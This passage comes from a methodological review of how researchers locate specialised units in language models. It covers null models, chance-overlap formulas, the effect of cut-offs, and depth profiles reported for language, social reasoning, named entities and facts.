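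The method can be applied to language models by replacing blocks with layers, synapses with selected units, and weights with the units' scores. For 1,310 equally weighted units, with half in layer 20 and the rest spread evenly across the other layers, the normalised entropy is 2.41/3.45, or 0.70.

A weighted measure of clustering mixes where the units are with how strongly they respond. Jones and colleagues still found clustering on some branches in a version of the model whose synapses were fixed at random positions, probably because training could strengthen synapses that happened to share a block. If only position matters, an unweighted count is the better choice.

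### Shuffled labels

The random draw treats units as independent, but the activations of units in the same layer are often correlated. A chance difference between two sets of sentences that affects one unit is therefore likely to affect others in its layer. Suppose units come in groups of 10 from the same layer, and the localizer selects either all of a group or none. The list of 1,310 units is then equivalent to 131 independent choices. A layer still has 41 selected units on average, but the standard deviation rises from 6.3 to about 20.

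Shuffling the stimulus labels takes these correlations into account. The researcher keeps the recorded activity, randomly reassigns the labels "sentence" and "non-words", reruns the localizer and counts the selected units in each layer. Repeating this many times shows how concentrated the selected units are when the labels are meaningless. If the stimuli are matched pairs of sentences, the researcher should swap labels within pairs, so that each pair still contributes one item to each condition.

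Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a sham contrast of this kind to test consistency rather than depth. The lists of units selected using two halves of the real materials shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the construction. The lists from two halves of the sham materials shared 1.03%, almost exactly the 1% expected by chance. If the sham lists had kept falling in the same few layers, they would have shared more units, so the result also suggests that the localizer has no strong built-in preference for certain depths.

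However, comparing against shuffled labels only rules out noise. Sentences differ from non-words in vocabulary and predictability, and a profile produced by either difference would pass the test.

### Matched units and matched contrasts

Some units have much larger or more variable activity than others. If these units are common at certain depths, a selection method that favours them will produce a concentrated profile whatever the task. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, raise this objection to the language localizer of AlKhamissi and colleagues. They note that a few outlier neurons have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and that even storing these values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. They think the localizer may have found outliers rather than a language network.

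The objection is stronger against a ranking by raw differences than against one by t-values, because multiplying all of a unit's values by 20 multiplies both the difference between the means and the standard deviations by 20, leaving t unchanged. The sham contrast would also have revealed outliers that appear regardless of the stimuli. But an outlier unit can still have a high t if it reliably tracks some feature of the text, and setting it to zero may then do damage unrelated to language.

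A null matched for activity addresses this. The researcher sorts all units into bins by the average size or variance of their activations on ordinary text, then replaces each selected unit with a random one from the same bin. Suppose the last four of 32 layers contain 40% of a model's most variable units, and the localizer selects only highly variable units. A simple random draw from all units would put 12.5% of the list in those four layers, but a draw matched for variance would put 40% there, so variance alone would be enough to explain an observed share of 40%.

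Tsvilodub and colleagues used a different control, the same number of units with the weakest response to their contrast. This comparison is useful, but it does not show what a typical set of units would do.

Researchers can also draw control units from the same layers as the selected ones. These controls suit tests of overlap and damage because they can rule out the possibility that any units from those layers would have given the same result. They cannot be used to test for concentration by depth, since they have the same depth profile as the selected units. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) takes a related approach, fixing the depth profile in advance by selecting the same fraction of neurons in every layer. This prevents shared depth from inflating the overlaps it reports, but it also means the selected neurons cannot show any concentration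 by depth.

A profile may also reflect difficulty or surprise rather than the function of interest. A second contrast, on something unrelated that the model finds about as hard, can check this. If both contrasts select units at the same depths, the profile is not specific to the function. Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran a similar check on overlap, replacing nouns or verbs with others of matching length and frequency while keeping the sentences grammatical. The units that responded to these substitutions had a 13.3% overlap with the agreement units, not far below the 15.3–23.2% overlap between different kinds of agreement. Comparing only with random units, which gives 1%, would have made the overlap within agreement look much more distinctive.

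Well-chosen stimuli reduce the need for such checks. In one set of materials, Tsvilodub and colleagues used the same story about a money-sharing game in both conditions and changed only the question, asking either what a player believed or how much money the player would receive. For other materials, with several target and control conditions, they also tried a stricter rule that scores each unit by its lowest t-value across all target-control pairs. A unit scores high only if its response to the targets differs from its response to every control, and often less than 1% of the units passed.

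### Untrained and unsuccessful networks

Architecture and prompts can concentrate the selected units in particular layers before a model has learned anything. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, trained a model with 410 million parameters from scratch and ran attribution patching at every step. For each task, they selected the top 983 MLP neurons from 24 layers of 4,096. Random selection would put about 41 in each layer, with a standard deviation of 6.2. On two tasks in which a noun has to agree with "this" or "these", 39–45% of the selected neurons were in the first layer, more than 50 standard deviations above the number expected by chance. The share was about the same before and after training, so the concentration is not evidence that the model learned to put grammar there.

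The prompts may explain part of this. When an adjective came between "these" and the noun, every neuron in the first layer scored exactly zero. In this family of models, a layer's attention and MLP steps run in parallel, so the first MLP step receives only the current token. First-layer neurons can therefore respond differently to the two versions of a prompt if they end in "this" and "these", but not if both end in the same adjective. Li and Li also found that inserting a random word instead of an adjective left the first-layer neurons in place. This does not obviously fit the explanation, unless the inserted words differed between versions. Li and Li leave the cause open.

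Even before training, the tasks with regular and irregular nouns shared 15.3% of their selected neurons, against 1% expected by chance. Li and Li conclude that uniform chance is the wrong baseline and instead divide the overlap by 4.2%, the average overlap at the first training step between each of these tasks and the version with an adjective. That baseline comes from two pairs of similar tasks in one small model, so it is unlikely to suit other studies. An untrained copy of the model under study would be a better baseline.

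Han and colleagues used GPT-2, a trained network that fails most of the tasks, as a control. In GPT-2, tasks from the same domain overlapped 2.7 times as much as tasks from different domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the six large models. Without the language tasks, the only ones GPT-2 handled well, the ratio fell to 1.6. This suggests that much of the separation between domains depends on being able to do the tasks, although GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training.

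They also ran two checks on whether similar wording could explain the pattern, though neither involved depth. Grouping the tasks by shared neurons recovered the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Grouping them by the similarity of their prompts gave between 0.04 and 0.39, depending on the measure. In a regression on pairs of tasks, belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after allowing for wording, but the effect was much smaller with the best available measure of sentence meaning (0.14) than with the other three (0.38 to 0.47).

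### Neighbouring layers and spin tests

Adjacent layers of the residual stream resemble each other because each layer only adds to what it receives. A peak at layer 20 therefore tends to come with high counts at layers 19 and 21. Statisticians call this spatial autocorrelation, and it is common in brain research too. Nearby brain regions tend to have similar connections, cell structure and gene activity, and *The cellular correlates and adolescent reorganisation of cortical myelination networks* warns that tests that treat them as independent produce too many false positives.

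If layers were independent, a correlation above 0.35 between two 32-layer profiles would be significant at the 5% level. To account for similarity between neighbouring layers, a standard approximation from time-series statistics multiplies the number of observations by (1 − rs)/(1 + rs), where r and s are the correlations between neighbours in the two profiles. If both are 0.9, the 32 layers count as only about three independent observations, and even a correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence that the profiles are related. Using more test sentences would make each profile more precise without adding layers.

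For maps of the cerebral cortex, the usual remedy is the spin test, which *Aging and metabolism contribute separately to brain–body health* describes. Researchers project the cortical surface onto a sphere, rotate one map by a random angle, and give each region the value of the rotated region that lands closest to it. They then recompute the correlation with the other, unrotated map, and repeat the process at least a thousand times. The rotated maps keep the original values and nearly all of their smoothness, but lose their alignment with the other map. If the real correlation is more extreme than nearly all of those from the rotated maps, the two maps match better than their smoothness alone would explain. Shuffling regions individually would destroy the smoothness and, according to *Cortical structural differences in major depressive disorder*, make the test unrealistically lenient.

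Layers are stacked in a line, so they can't be rotated like a sphere. The closest equivalent is to shift a profile along the stack and move any values that pass the last layer back to the start. This places the first and last layers next to each other, even though they are very different. A 32-layer model also has only 32 such shifts, including the original, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03.

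Brain researchers have alternatives for structures without a spherical surface. *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation* describes BrainSMASH, which randomly permutes the values in a map, then smooths and rescales them until values a given distance apart are as similar as in the original map. Moran spectral randomisation uses a table of distances between locations to generate random maps with the same autocorrelation as the original. *Cognition emerges from phase dynamics of intrinsic coordination* uses it for the cerebellum and for structures beneath the cortex. Both methods could work with layers if the distance between two layers is the number of steps between them, though 32 points are few for estimating how similarity falls with distance.

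All these methods test whether two maps match, not whether one map is concentrated. A permutation can test only a statistic that it changes, and shifting a profile or permuting its layers leaves the effective number of layers unchanged. *Multi-scale spatial testing recovers gene programs missed by existing detection methods* illustrates the choice of permutation with a brain atlas of 3.9 million cells, shuffling gene activity across the whole atlas, within each slice of tissue, or between blocks of a slice. In a language model, shuffling the selected units across the whole model tests any kind of concentration. Shuffling them within layers changes no measure of depth, so it is useful only for testing overlap. Moving blocks of, say, four consecutive layers keeps the effective number fixed but changes the mean depth distance, so it tests whether the fullest blocks lie close together.

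For the residual stream, a better null would move each coordinate's whole run of layers together. The previous section's example had 57 coordinates, each selective after 23 consecutive layers, which together fill the list of 1,310. In a 32-layer model, a run of 23 layers can start at any of the first 10 layers. Every such run covers layers 10 to 23, but only one of the 10 covers layer 1. Random placement therefore puts all 57 coordinates in each of layers 10 to 23 and about six in each of the first and last layers. The average profile has an effective number of 28.5 layers, lower than the 31.6 for independent units, and it peaks in the middle layers for reasons unrelated to language.

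### Chance overlap

Two sets of specialised units can lie at the same depth and have few or no units in common, so overlap needs its own null. If two random sets each hold a fraction p of a model's N units, a given unit has probability p² of being in both. The sets share about p²N units, and together they cover 2pN − p²N. The Jaccard index expected by chance is therefore about

p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p / (2 − p)

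If two random sets each contain a fraction p of the units, the Jaccard index expected by chance is about 0.05% for p = 0.1% and 0.5% for p = 1%. As a percentage of one set, the chance overlap is p, about twice as much. If s is the overlap as a fraction of one set and the two sets are equally large, the Jaccard index is s/(2 − s), so an overlap of 15.3% corresponds to a Jaccard index of 8.3%. Without this conversion, figures from different papers can differ about twofold even when the overlap is the same.

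The maximum possible Jaccard index is lower for sets of unequal size. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits, which are sets of connections between model components that suffice for a task. The circuit for subject-verb agreement had 0.71% of the connections on average, and the one for questions about coloured objects had 3.00%. If the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger, their Jaccard index would be 0.24, compared with about 0.006 by chance. Nearly all the overlaps they measured were significantly above chance for connections drawn uniformly at random, although the median was just 0.11. They note that whether an overlap is significant depends on how one models a random circuit. A real circuit has to link the input to the output, and random circuits that did so would probably overlap more than uniform draws do.

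Shared depth raises chance overlap too. Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the shares of two equally large sets in layer i. A layer has N/L units, of which the sets hold kpᵢ and kqᵢ, so they share on average kpᵢ × kqᵢ / (N/L) units there. Adding up the layers and dividing by k gives

s = (k/N) × L × Σ pᵢqᵢ

If both sets are spread evenly across the layers, this reduces to k/N. If both instead have half their units in layer 20 of a 32-layer model and the other half spread evenly over the remaining 31, the sum is 0.258 and the chance overlap rises from 1% to 8.3% of each set.

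The formula shows how much shared depth could contribute to the overlap that Han and colleagues found between tasks. They selected 0.1% of the MLP neurons, and their deepest model has 88 layers. If all the neurons for two tasks lay in one layer of that model, choosing them at random within it would give an overlap of 8.8%, or a Jaccard index of 4.6%. Tasks from the same domain had an average index of 12.9%, so these tasks must share particular neurons, not just a depth. Shared depth alone could produce even the 3.0% index between domains only if almost all the neurons were in one or two layers.

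### The effect of the cut-off

The same set of scores can look concentrated or spread out depending on the cut-off. Suppose that the 1,000 highest-scoring units of the 32-layer model are all in layer 20, and that the remaining units are in random order. The top 0.1% is 131 units, all in layer 20, so the effective number of layers is 1. The top 1% includes all 1,000 and 310 others, which raises the effective number to 3.8. The top 5% includes the 1,000 and more than 5,500 others, which raises it to 27. Researchers who report the measure at several cut-offs don't have to defend any one of them.

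The cut-off also affects overlap. The table compares the average Jaccard indices that Han and colleagues report at four cut-offs with the value for random sets.

| Share of neurons selected | Chance | Same domain | Different domains | Ratio of same to different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.025% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

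Overlap between domains rises fourfold from the strictest cut-off to the loosest, but relative to chance it falls from about 96 times to 4 times. Part of this fall is mathematical, because two sets that each contained the whole model would overlap completely even by chance. Han and colleagues also suggest that weaker neurons are less specialised. The difference between domains stays significant at every cut-off, but a claim that domains are "four times" as separate applies only to the top 0.1%.

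Kryvosheieva and colleagues found the same with residual-stream units. Constructions involving quantifiers shared 2.1% of their units at a 1% cut-off, about twice the chance level, and 7.1% at a 5% cut-off, only 1.4 times chance. Their charts for cut-offs of 0.5% and 5% list the random overlap as 0.00%, but it should equal the cut-off. The sham contrast gave overlaps of 0.54% and 4.99%, which confirms this.

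The overlap expected by chance grows even faster with the cut-off when more than two sets are compared. *RACE* (2026) measures how many neurons all three of its task domains share, and reports that this overlap rises moderately for MLP neurons as the cut-off widens from 1% to 10%. For three random sets that each contain a fraction p of the neurons, the expected index is p³/(1 − (1 − p)³), which grows about a hundredfold over that range, from 0.003% to 0.37%.

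The scoring rule can matter as much as the cut-off. When Li and Li ranked neurons by the absolute size of their attribution scores instead of taking only the highest positive ones, the new list for a task had a Jaccard index of at most 0.28 with the old one. Using a significance threshold instead of a fixed percentage doesn't solve the problem, because larger stimulus sets make more units significant and so lengthen the list.

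### How many random draws

For the simple draw, a formula gives the null distribution. Most other nulls require simulation, and the number of simulations limits the strength of the conclusion. If b of n random draws are at least as extreme as the real result, the empirical p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (n + 1)

The added 1 counts the real result as one of the possible outcomes. If the specialised units were no different from random ones, the real result would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all n + 1 results. It would come first with probability 1/(n + 1), which is the lowest p-value that n draws can give. *Integrating brainstem and cortical functional architectures* applies this rule to 10,000 rotations and gives 0.0001 as the smallest possible p-value.

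AlKhamissi and colleagues drew three random sets per model, so the smallest possible p-value for any single model is 0.25. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used four random seeds, which lowers the minimum to 0.2. A few draws can still show roughly how large an effect to expect from random units, and averaging over several models strengthens the overall comparison, but establishing significance at the 5% level in a single model takes at least 19 draws. Testing each of 32 layers separately, with the threshold divided by 32 to correct for the number of tests, takes at least 639.

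Using only a few random draws is understandable in ablation experiments, where each random set requires rerunning the model on the whole test. But counting how many random units fall in each layer doesn't require running the model, so an ordinary laptop can make 10,000 draws in seconds.

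## Where specialised units fall by depth

Researchers have published depth profiles for language in general, individual human languages, reasoning about other minds, facts and a range of everyday tasks. Most of these profiles show how many selected units each layer contains, without a random selection of units for comparison. Some differences between functions are still large. In one model, 99% of the neurons chosen for well-known people and places are in the first six of 28 layers, whereas in several other models, neurons for particular languages are mostly in the second half of the layers.

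### Language, sums and false beliefs

AlKhamissi and colleagues mapped the language units, the top 1% of residual-stream units, in 18 models with up to 13 billion parameters. These units cluster in certain layers. Their distribution stays much the same after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests.

A list of the top 1% shows where the strongest responders are, but not how common selectivity is in each layer. To measure that, the researchers took the units in each layer whose responses to sentences and non-words differed significantly (p below 0.05 after correcting for the number of tests), added up their values of 1 − p, and divided by the total number of units in the layer. Each significant unit adds between 0.95 and 1, so this selectivity index is close to the share of units that are significantly selective. But with 240 items per condition, a difference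 of only 0.18 standard deviations gives a p-value of 0.05 before correction, so a layer can have a high index even if none of its units separates the two conditions well.

For 10 of the models, AlKhamissi and colleagues drew the same charts for hard sums and for false-belief stories. The units for hard sums cluster, as the language units do, but those for false beliefs are spread over more of the layers. The researchers suggest this may be because there were only ten stories of each kind. A rough calculation supports this. If a unit's mean response differs by half a standard deviation between conditions, its expected t is about 5.5 with 240 items per condition but only 1.1 with 10. About 14% of irrelevant units would reach 1.1 by chance. In a model with 131,072 units, that is about 18,000 units, and only 1,310 are selected, so units selected by chance could easily hide a real cluster.

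### Social reasoning

Tsvilodub and colleagues used far more material, with 100 stories for each of 14 conditions, and ran their localizers on 20 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The stories form four sets:

- **Latent beliefs:** stories about false beliefs and unfulfilled desires, compared with outdated photographs, plain descriptions and mechanical causes.
- **Communicative intent:** deceptive and ironic remarks, compared with literal and meaningless ones.
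- **Game beliefs:** why a player in a money-sharing game acted as they did, compared with how much money the player received.
- **Moral intent:** knowingly harming someone else, compared with accidentally harming oneself.

Five of the eight localizers compare the pooled targets with the pooled controls, one for each set and one for all the sets together. The other three apply the stricter rule described earlier, under which a unit must separate the targets from every control. All eight use residual-stream units at the last token before the answer. They keep only significant units, up to 1% of the model, ranked by the absolute size of t, so a unit that responds less to the target stories than to the controls can also qualify.

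Units for communicative intent are concentrated in the last layers, while those for latent beliefs lie in the middle to late layers. Units for game beliefs have a similar distribution across layers to those for latent beliefs. These patterns look similar in small and large models.

The communicative-intent units may sit in late layers mainly because of the test's answer format, rather than because of how the model understands intentions. Every item in that set offers the same four answers: literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless. "Deceitful" and "ironic" are right only for target stories, and "literal" and "meaningless" only for controls. A unit that merely helps to produce the word "ironic" would therefore pass the test, and such units are likely to be in the last layers, where the model's next word is determined. The latent-belief stories have less of this problem, since the right answer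 might be "bowl" in one story and "outdoors" in another. Tsvilodub and colleagues list this difference in answer format among their limitations. Moral intent has a milder version of the problem, because its target questions offer "permissible" and "forbidden" while its controls offer "a good idea" and "a bad idea", and its depth profile also differs from the one for latent beliefs.

One of the two studies finds the units for false beliefs spread out, while the other finds them concentrated in the middle to late layers. The studies use different models, ranking rules and numbers of stories, and they read from different tokens, so the disagreement has no single obvious cause.

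*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) reports that the 1,000 units most selective for each personality trait in Llama 3 fall mainly in two bands, at layers 6–11 and 16–19. Units for agreeableness are common in the earliest layers, whereas those for negative emotionality are sparse there and become more common later. The paper links the early agreeableness units to instruction tuning, which rewards cooperative answers. Running the same selection on the model before instruction tuning would test this.

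### Modules found without a contrast

All the profiles above start from a function that the researchers chose. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, let the groups emerge from the activity instead. They ran 7,000 texts, on topics from coding to ethics, through three Qwen2.5 models and recorded the average size of each MLP neuron's activity on each text, standardised so that neurons are comparable. An algorithm then sorted all the neurons and all the texts into K modules, each pairing a set of neurons with a set of texts, so as to maximise

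ξ × B, where B = K / Σ 1/(|Uₖ||Sₖ|)

Here ξ is the average activity of neurons on texts in their own module, and |Uₖ| and |Sₖ| are the numbers of neurons and texts in module k. B is higher when modules are similar in size. Two modules with 10 neurons and 10 texts each give a B of 100, but one with 19 neurons and 19 texts and another with 1 of each give about 2. The algorithm moves one neuron at a time to whichever module raises the score most, does the same for the texts, and repeats until nothing moves. A language model then names each module based on the texts that activate it most.

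With ten modules in Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the profiles vary widely:

- Information retrieval and short, direct queries peak in layers 1 and 2.
- Algorithmic programming peaks in layer 23 and role-playing in layer 26.
- Mathematics and physics have two peaks, in layers 15 and 32.
- Writing is spread broadly over the middle layers.
- Translation and linguistics are nearly flat.
- One module for non-English text is concentrated in the early and late layers, with few neurons in the middle.

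Yu and colleagues conclude that simple functions rely on early layers and complex reasoning on later ones. Prompt length could also explain the early peaks. The direct queries are mostly one line long, and in a short text the opening tokens make up more of the average. Neurons that respond strongly to the start of any text would then look specialised for short queries.

The profiles also depend on one another, because every neuron belongs to exactly one module and every layer has the same number of neurons. If the programming module has more than its share of layer 23, other modules must have fewer neurons there. There is also no cut-off, so even a neuron with no clear preference is assigned to a module, and B favours moving it to a small one. Running the same algorithm on shuffled activity and comparing the peaks would show how much of the pattern the procedure itself creates.

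### Neurons for one human language

In 2024, groups led by Tang, Kojima and Zhao reported that neurons specific to one human language lie mostly in the early and late layers. This suggested that a model converts text into a shared representation, often one close to English, works on it in the middle layers, and then converts the result back into the original language. *NeuronMoE* (2026) uses this distribution of neurons to decide how many experts to give each layer of a multilingual model.

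Newer models often lack the early group. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) studied 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and two Aya Expanse models. It used language activation probability entropy (LAPE), the score Tang's group introduced. An MLP neuron's LAPE is the entropy of its activation rates across languages, after each rate is divided by their sum. For example, a neuron active on 30% of German tokens and 1% of tokens in each of four other languages has an entropy of 0.53, while one equally active in all five has 1.61. The neurons with the lowest entropy count as language-specific.

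In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the top 1% of neurons by this score are concentrated in layers 17–28 and peak at 27–28, with only small bumps around layers 3–4 and 8–9. This chart pools all the languages, though Tibetan has 1,492 neurons and Swedish about 380. Tibetan and Chinese neurons are the most concentrated in deep layers, so they shift the total towards later layers. They can't account for all of the late concentration, because the Germanic languages also peak around layers 24–26.

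Several other studies find a similar concentration in later layers. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) places most language-specific neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in layers 24–28, and *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) finds both language and culture neurons mainly in the upper layers of four models. Both studies select neurons by low entropy, so they do not independently support the scoring method. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) applies an entropy score to sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons. In Llama 3.2 1B, it finds features for one language in the middle to late layers and features shared by 9 to 15 languages in the early to middle layers.

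Gurgurov and colleagues obtained more independent evidence by converting the residual stream after each layer into token scores and identifying the language of the top predictions. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, the target language emerged mainly in layers 25–30. Many of the late neurons may therefore help to choose the output language instead of recognising the input language.

Some models still have the early group. In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025), researchers boosted language-specific neurons in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, one layer at a time and scored how far the output moved towards the intended language. The effect was largest at layer 19 and smallest at layer 10. Boosting the first few layers had a weaker effect, and boosting the middle layers often had none. The non-English module that Yu and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-3B also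 fits this pattern.

*Language-Specific Layer Matters* (2025) assigns language-specific processing to the earlier layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that processes images and text. The number of neurons active for non-English text falls with depth, while their overlap with the neurons active for English rises to a peak. The paper defines the layers before this peak as language-specific, so its definition rules out a language-specific group in the late layers.

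A more basic objection is that language information may be present at every depth. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, averaged the residual stream of Llama 3.2 1B over each sentence and trained a classifier to recognise about 200 languages from these averages. Its F-score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) was 0.91 in the first of the 16 layers and never fell below 0.88. They also compared translations of the same sentences into Spanish, Portuguese and French, and found that 98–99% were closest to the average for their own language in layers 1, 8 and 16.

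These results show that the middle layers contain some trace of the language, but those layers may still have few specialised neurons. The classifier combines 2,048 coordinates, so it can detect a direction spread thinly over all of them. The residual stream can also carry information about the input language from the first layer to the last without any neuron in between adding to it. Martins and Dunn themselves propose that some layers express language identity more strongly than others.

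### Names and facts

The idea that facts are stored in the MLP steps of the middle layers comes mainly from 2022 work by Meng and colleagues on editing facts in GPT models. They studied the last token of the subject's name, such as "Merkel" in a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue. More recent work on the same token position finds that the processing happens in earlier layers and is less confined to one place.

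Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for "entity cells", MLP neurons that respond to one person, place or organisation. They took 200 popular entities and wrote several prompts about each, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they standardised each neuron's activity against generic prompts and computed

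S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

across the prompts, where z is the standardised activity. A neuron with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 72, while one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 2 scores 18. For each entity, they kept only the top neuron.

In Qwen2.5-7B, 198 of the 200 entity cells were in layers 0–5. An even spread over the model's 28 layers would put about 43 there, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The other six models also had entity cells mainly in early layers.

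However, the score may favour early layers. The prompts about one entity differ in the words before the name, and in early layers fewer attention steps have mixed those words into the name's position. Activity there should therefore vary less between prompts, which raises S whether or not a neuron identifies the entity. Yona and colleagues argue that the pattern is empirical because the ranking covers all layers, but ranking all layers doesn't remove this bias. Their stronger evidence is that reversing the sign of the chosen neuron's activity impaired recall about the matching entity in 131 of the 200 cases. This shows that many early neurons matter, but not that later ones don't.

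Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, avoid this bias by testing layers directly. They used 2,000 facts each for LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each fact, they copied the subject's residual stream after a given layer into all later layers, to stop any further processing of the name, and looked for the earliest layer after which the model still answered correctly. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, although some facts needed 15 or 20 layers.

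They then replaced the name's activity with activity from a different name in as many of the earlier layers as possible. The remaining layers form a minimal path, meaning that removing any one of them loses the answer. Paths had about six steps in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the original token vector. A third of the paths in LLaMA and 79% of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer, so the layers needed for a fact are not always adjacent.

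Even the representation at the end of the path does not always store the complete fact. When later layers received only this finished representation, and all earlier layers received activity from the other name, LLaMA failed on 44.5% of facts and Qwen on 56%. In those cases, other positions in the prompt must also have used the name's activity from earlier layers.

Both studies examine only the name itself. Hochman and colleagues cite evidence that deeper attention and MLP steps at later tokens also supply factual knowledge when the relation comes after the name, as in "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is". A search at the last token of the prompt could therefore find factual units much deeper in the same model.

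### How the method shifts a profile

The choice of token affects several of these comparisons. AlKhamissi and colleagues measured language units at the last token but averaged over all tokens for sums and false beliefs, so the contrast between clustered language units and spread-out belief units may partly reflect this difference in method. If a story has 100 tokens and a unit's value rises by 2 on the five earlier tokens where a belief becomes false, its average rises by only 0.1, and a reading at the last token misses the rise. Readings taken just before an answer favour units that help produce the answer, which tend to be in late layers.

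Attribution patching at the last token can exclude early layers. When both prompts end in the same word, neurons at that token score exactly zero until attention brings in information that differs between the prompts, as Li and Li found in the first layer of their model. If that first happens in layer 12, no MLP neuron in layers 1–11 can be selected. This may help explain why Han and colleagues found neurons for their four domains in the middle to late layers.

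The gradient does not inherently favour late layers, since the residual stream carries early contributions directly to the output as well as through later layers. But an early neuron's effect passes through more nonlinear steps, so a linear estimate of it is more likely to be too high or too low. Gradient methods can also keep selecting the same influential neurons whatever the task. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes a group of 27 "routing" neurons that made up an average of 7.3 of the 20 top-scoring neurons for a fact, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Removing the routing neurons improved factual recall. If such neurons are concentrated in one layer, the profiles of many unrelated functions will peak there.

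Residual-stream profiles have the problem of repeated coordinates described earlier, so the latent-belief profile of Tsvilodub and colleagues could look "middle to late" even if all the computation took place in the middle. Profiles of MLP neurons avoid this problem but have other biases. For instance, Gurgurov and colleagues discard neurons whose activity never exceeds the 95th percentile for the whole model. If activity is generally higher in late layers, more late neurons pass this filter. A random sample of the neurons that pass would show how much of the late peak the filter creates.

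### Agreement between profiles

The table lists the main profiles. "None" in the last column means that the profile is a chart without a null model for depth.

| Function | Source and models | Units and selection | Position | Null for depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | AlKhamissi and colleagues, 18 models | Residual stream, top 1% | Clustered | None |
| Hard sums | AlKhamissi and colleagues, 10 models | Residual stream, top 1% | Clustered | None |
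| False beliefs | AlKhamissi and colleagues, 10 models | Residual stream, top 1% | More spread out | None |
| Latent beliefs | Tsvilodub and colleagues, 20 models | Residual stream, significant units up to 1% | Middle to late | None |
| Communicative intent | Tsvilodub and colleagues, 20 models | Residual stream, significant units up to 1% | Last layers | None |
| Ten modules | Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | All MLP neurons, no cut-off | Varies by module | None |
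| One human language | Gurgurov and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | MLP neurons, top 1% by LAPE | Layers 17–28 of 32 | None |
| Named entities | Yona and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | MLP neurons, top one per entity | 99% in the first 6 of 28 layers | None, but far from an even spread |
| Facts, at the name | Hochman and colleagues, two models | Whole layers, by patching | Complete by layer 4.6 of 32 or 8.0 of 36 on average | Not applicable |

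*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) tracks neurons for particular concepts through the training of a 24-layer model. Before training, the first layer already had more of these neurons than any other layer, and this pattern grew stronger early in training. Later, the count dipped at layer 10 and peaked at two deeper layers. The deeper peaks therefore came from training, but a high count in the first layer is not by itself evidence of learning, as Li and Li also found for grammar.

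The finding that models process names in early layers has the best support across methods, since a search for stable neurons and a patching experiment on whole layers agree in different models. There is also good evidence that language-specific neurons concentrate in late layers in Llama 3.1, where the language of the predicted words emerges at similar depths. Only some models seem to have a second group of these neurons in early layers. The depth profile for social reasoning changes with the stories and the readings, so there is little basis yet for assigning it a depth.

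Hochman and colleagues also measured how much the depth of a path can depend on one methodological choice, the activity given to skipped layers. For about 80% of facts, they found a second, longer path that still produced the right answer. When the skipped layers received activity from a different name, these backup paths ended on average at layer 13.9 in LLaMA and 18.1 in Qwen. When the skipped layers instead received a copy of the right name's earlier activity, the averages were 17.7 and 20.9. The number of layers in each path hardly changed. The depth of the main paths also hardly changed, but the search procedure limits it in advance. It is unclear whether the models use the backup paths in normal operation.

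## Different units within the same layers

A depth profile shows how many units were selected in each layer, but not which ones. Two tasks with identical profiles may therefore rely on the same units, partly overlapping sets, or entirely different ones. For example, if grammar and arithmetic each depend on 400 of the 4,096 units in layer 20 of a model and on no units in other layers, their profiles are identical. This would be true whether they used the same 400 units, so that damaging those units ruined both tasks, or had no units in common, so that each task survived the loss of the other's units.

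Separation is a relation between sets of units, unlike concentration, which describes a single set. Measuring it requires comparing the overlap between lists of units with the overlap expected by chance. For two random lists that each hold 0.1% of a model's units, the expected Jaccard index is about 0.05%. Separation has no spatial meaning inside a layer because the layer's units have no fixed order. Separate grammar and arithmetic units in layer 20, for example, do not form two distinct patches.

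### Faces, objects and small networks

Evidence of separation in artificial networks predates the work on large language models. *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) studied convolutional networks, a standard design for recognising images. Networks trained only on objects were poor at recognising faces, and networks trained only on faces were poor at recognising objects. A network trained on both tasks split into two subnetworks, one for faces and one for objects, although nothing in its design required this. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues had reported something similar in 2019 for small recurrent networks trained on many simple tasks, in which some groups of neurons were active during only one task.

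Han and colleagues cite both results as precedents for their study. They point out that much of the earlier work on specialised neurons did not start from the known divisions of the human brain or try to cover higher-level cognition broadly. With their 46 tasks, they try to do both.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

The tasks fall into four domains, each matched to a network of the human brain that researchers associate with that kind of thinking:

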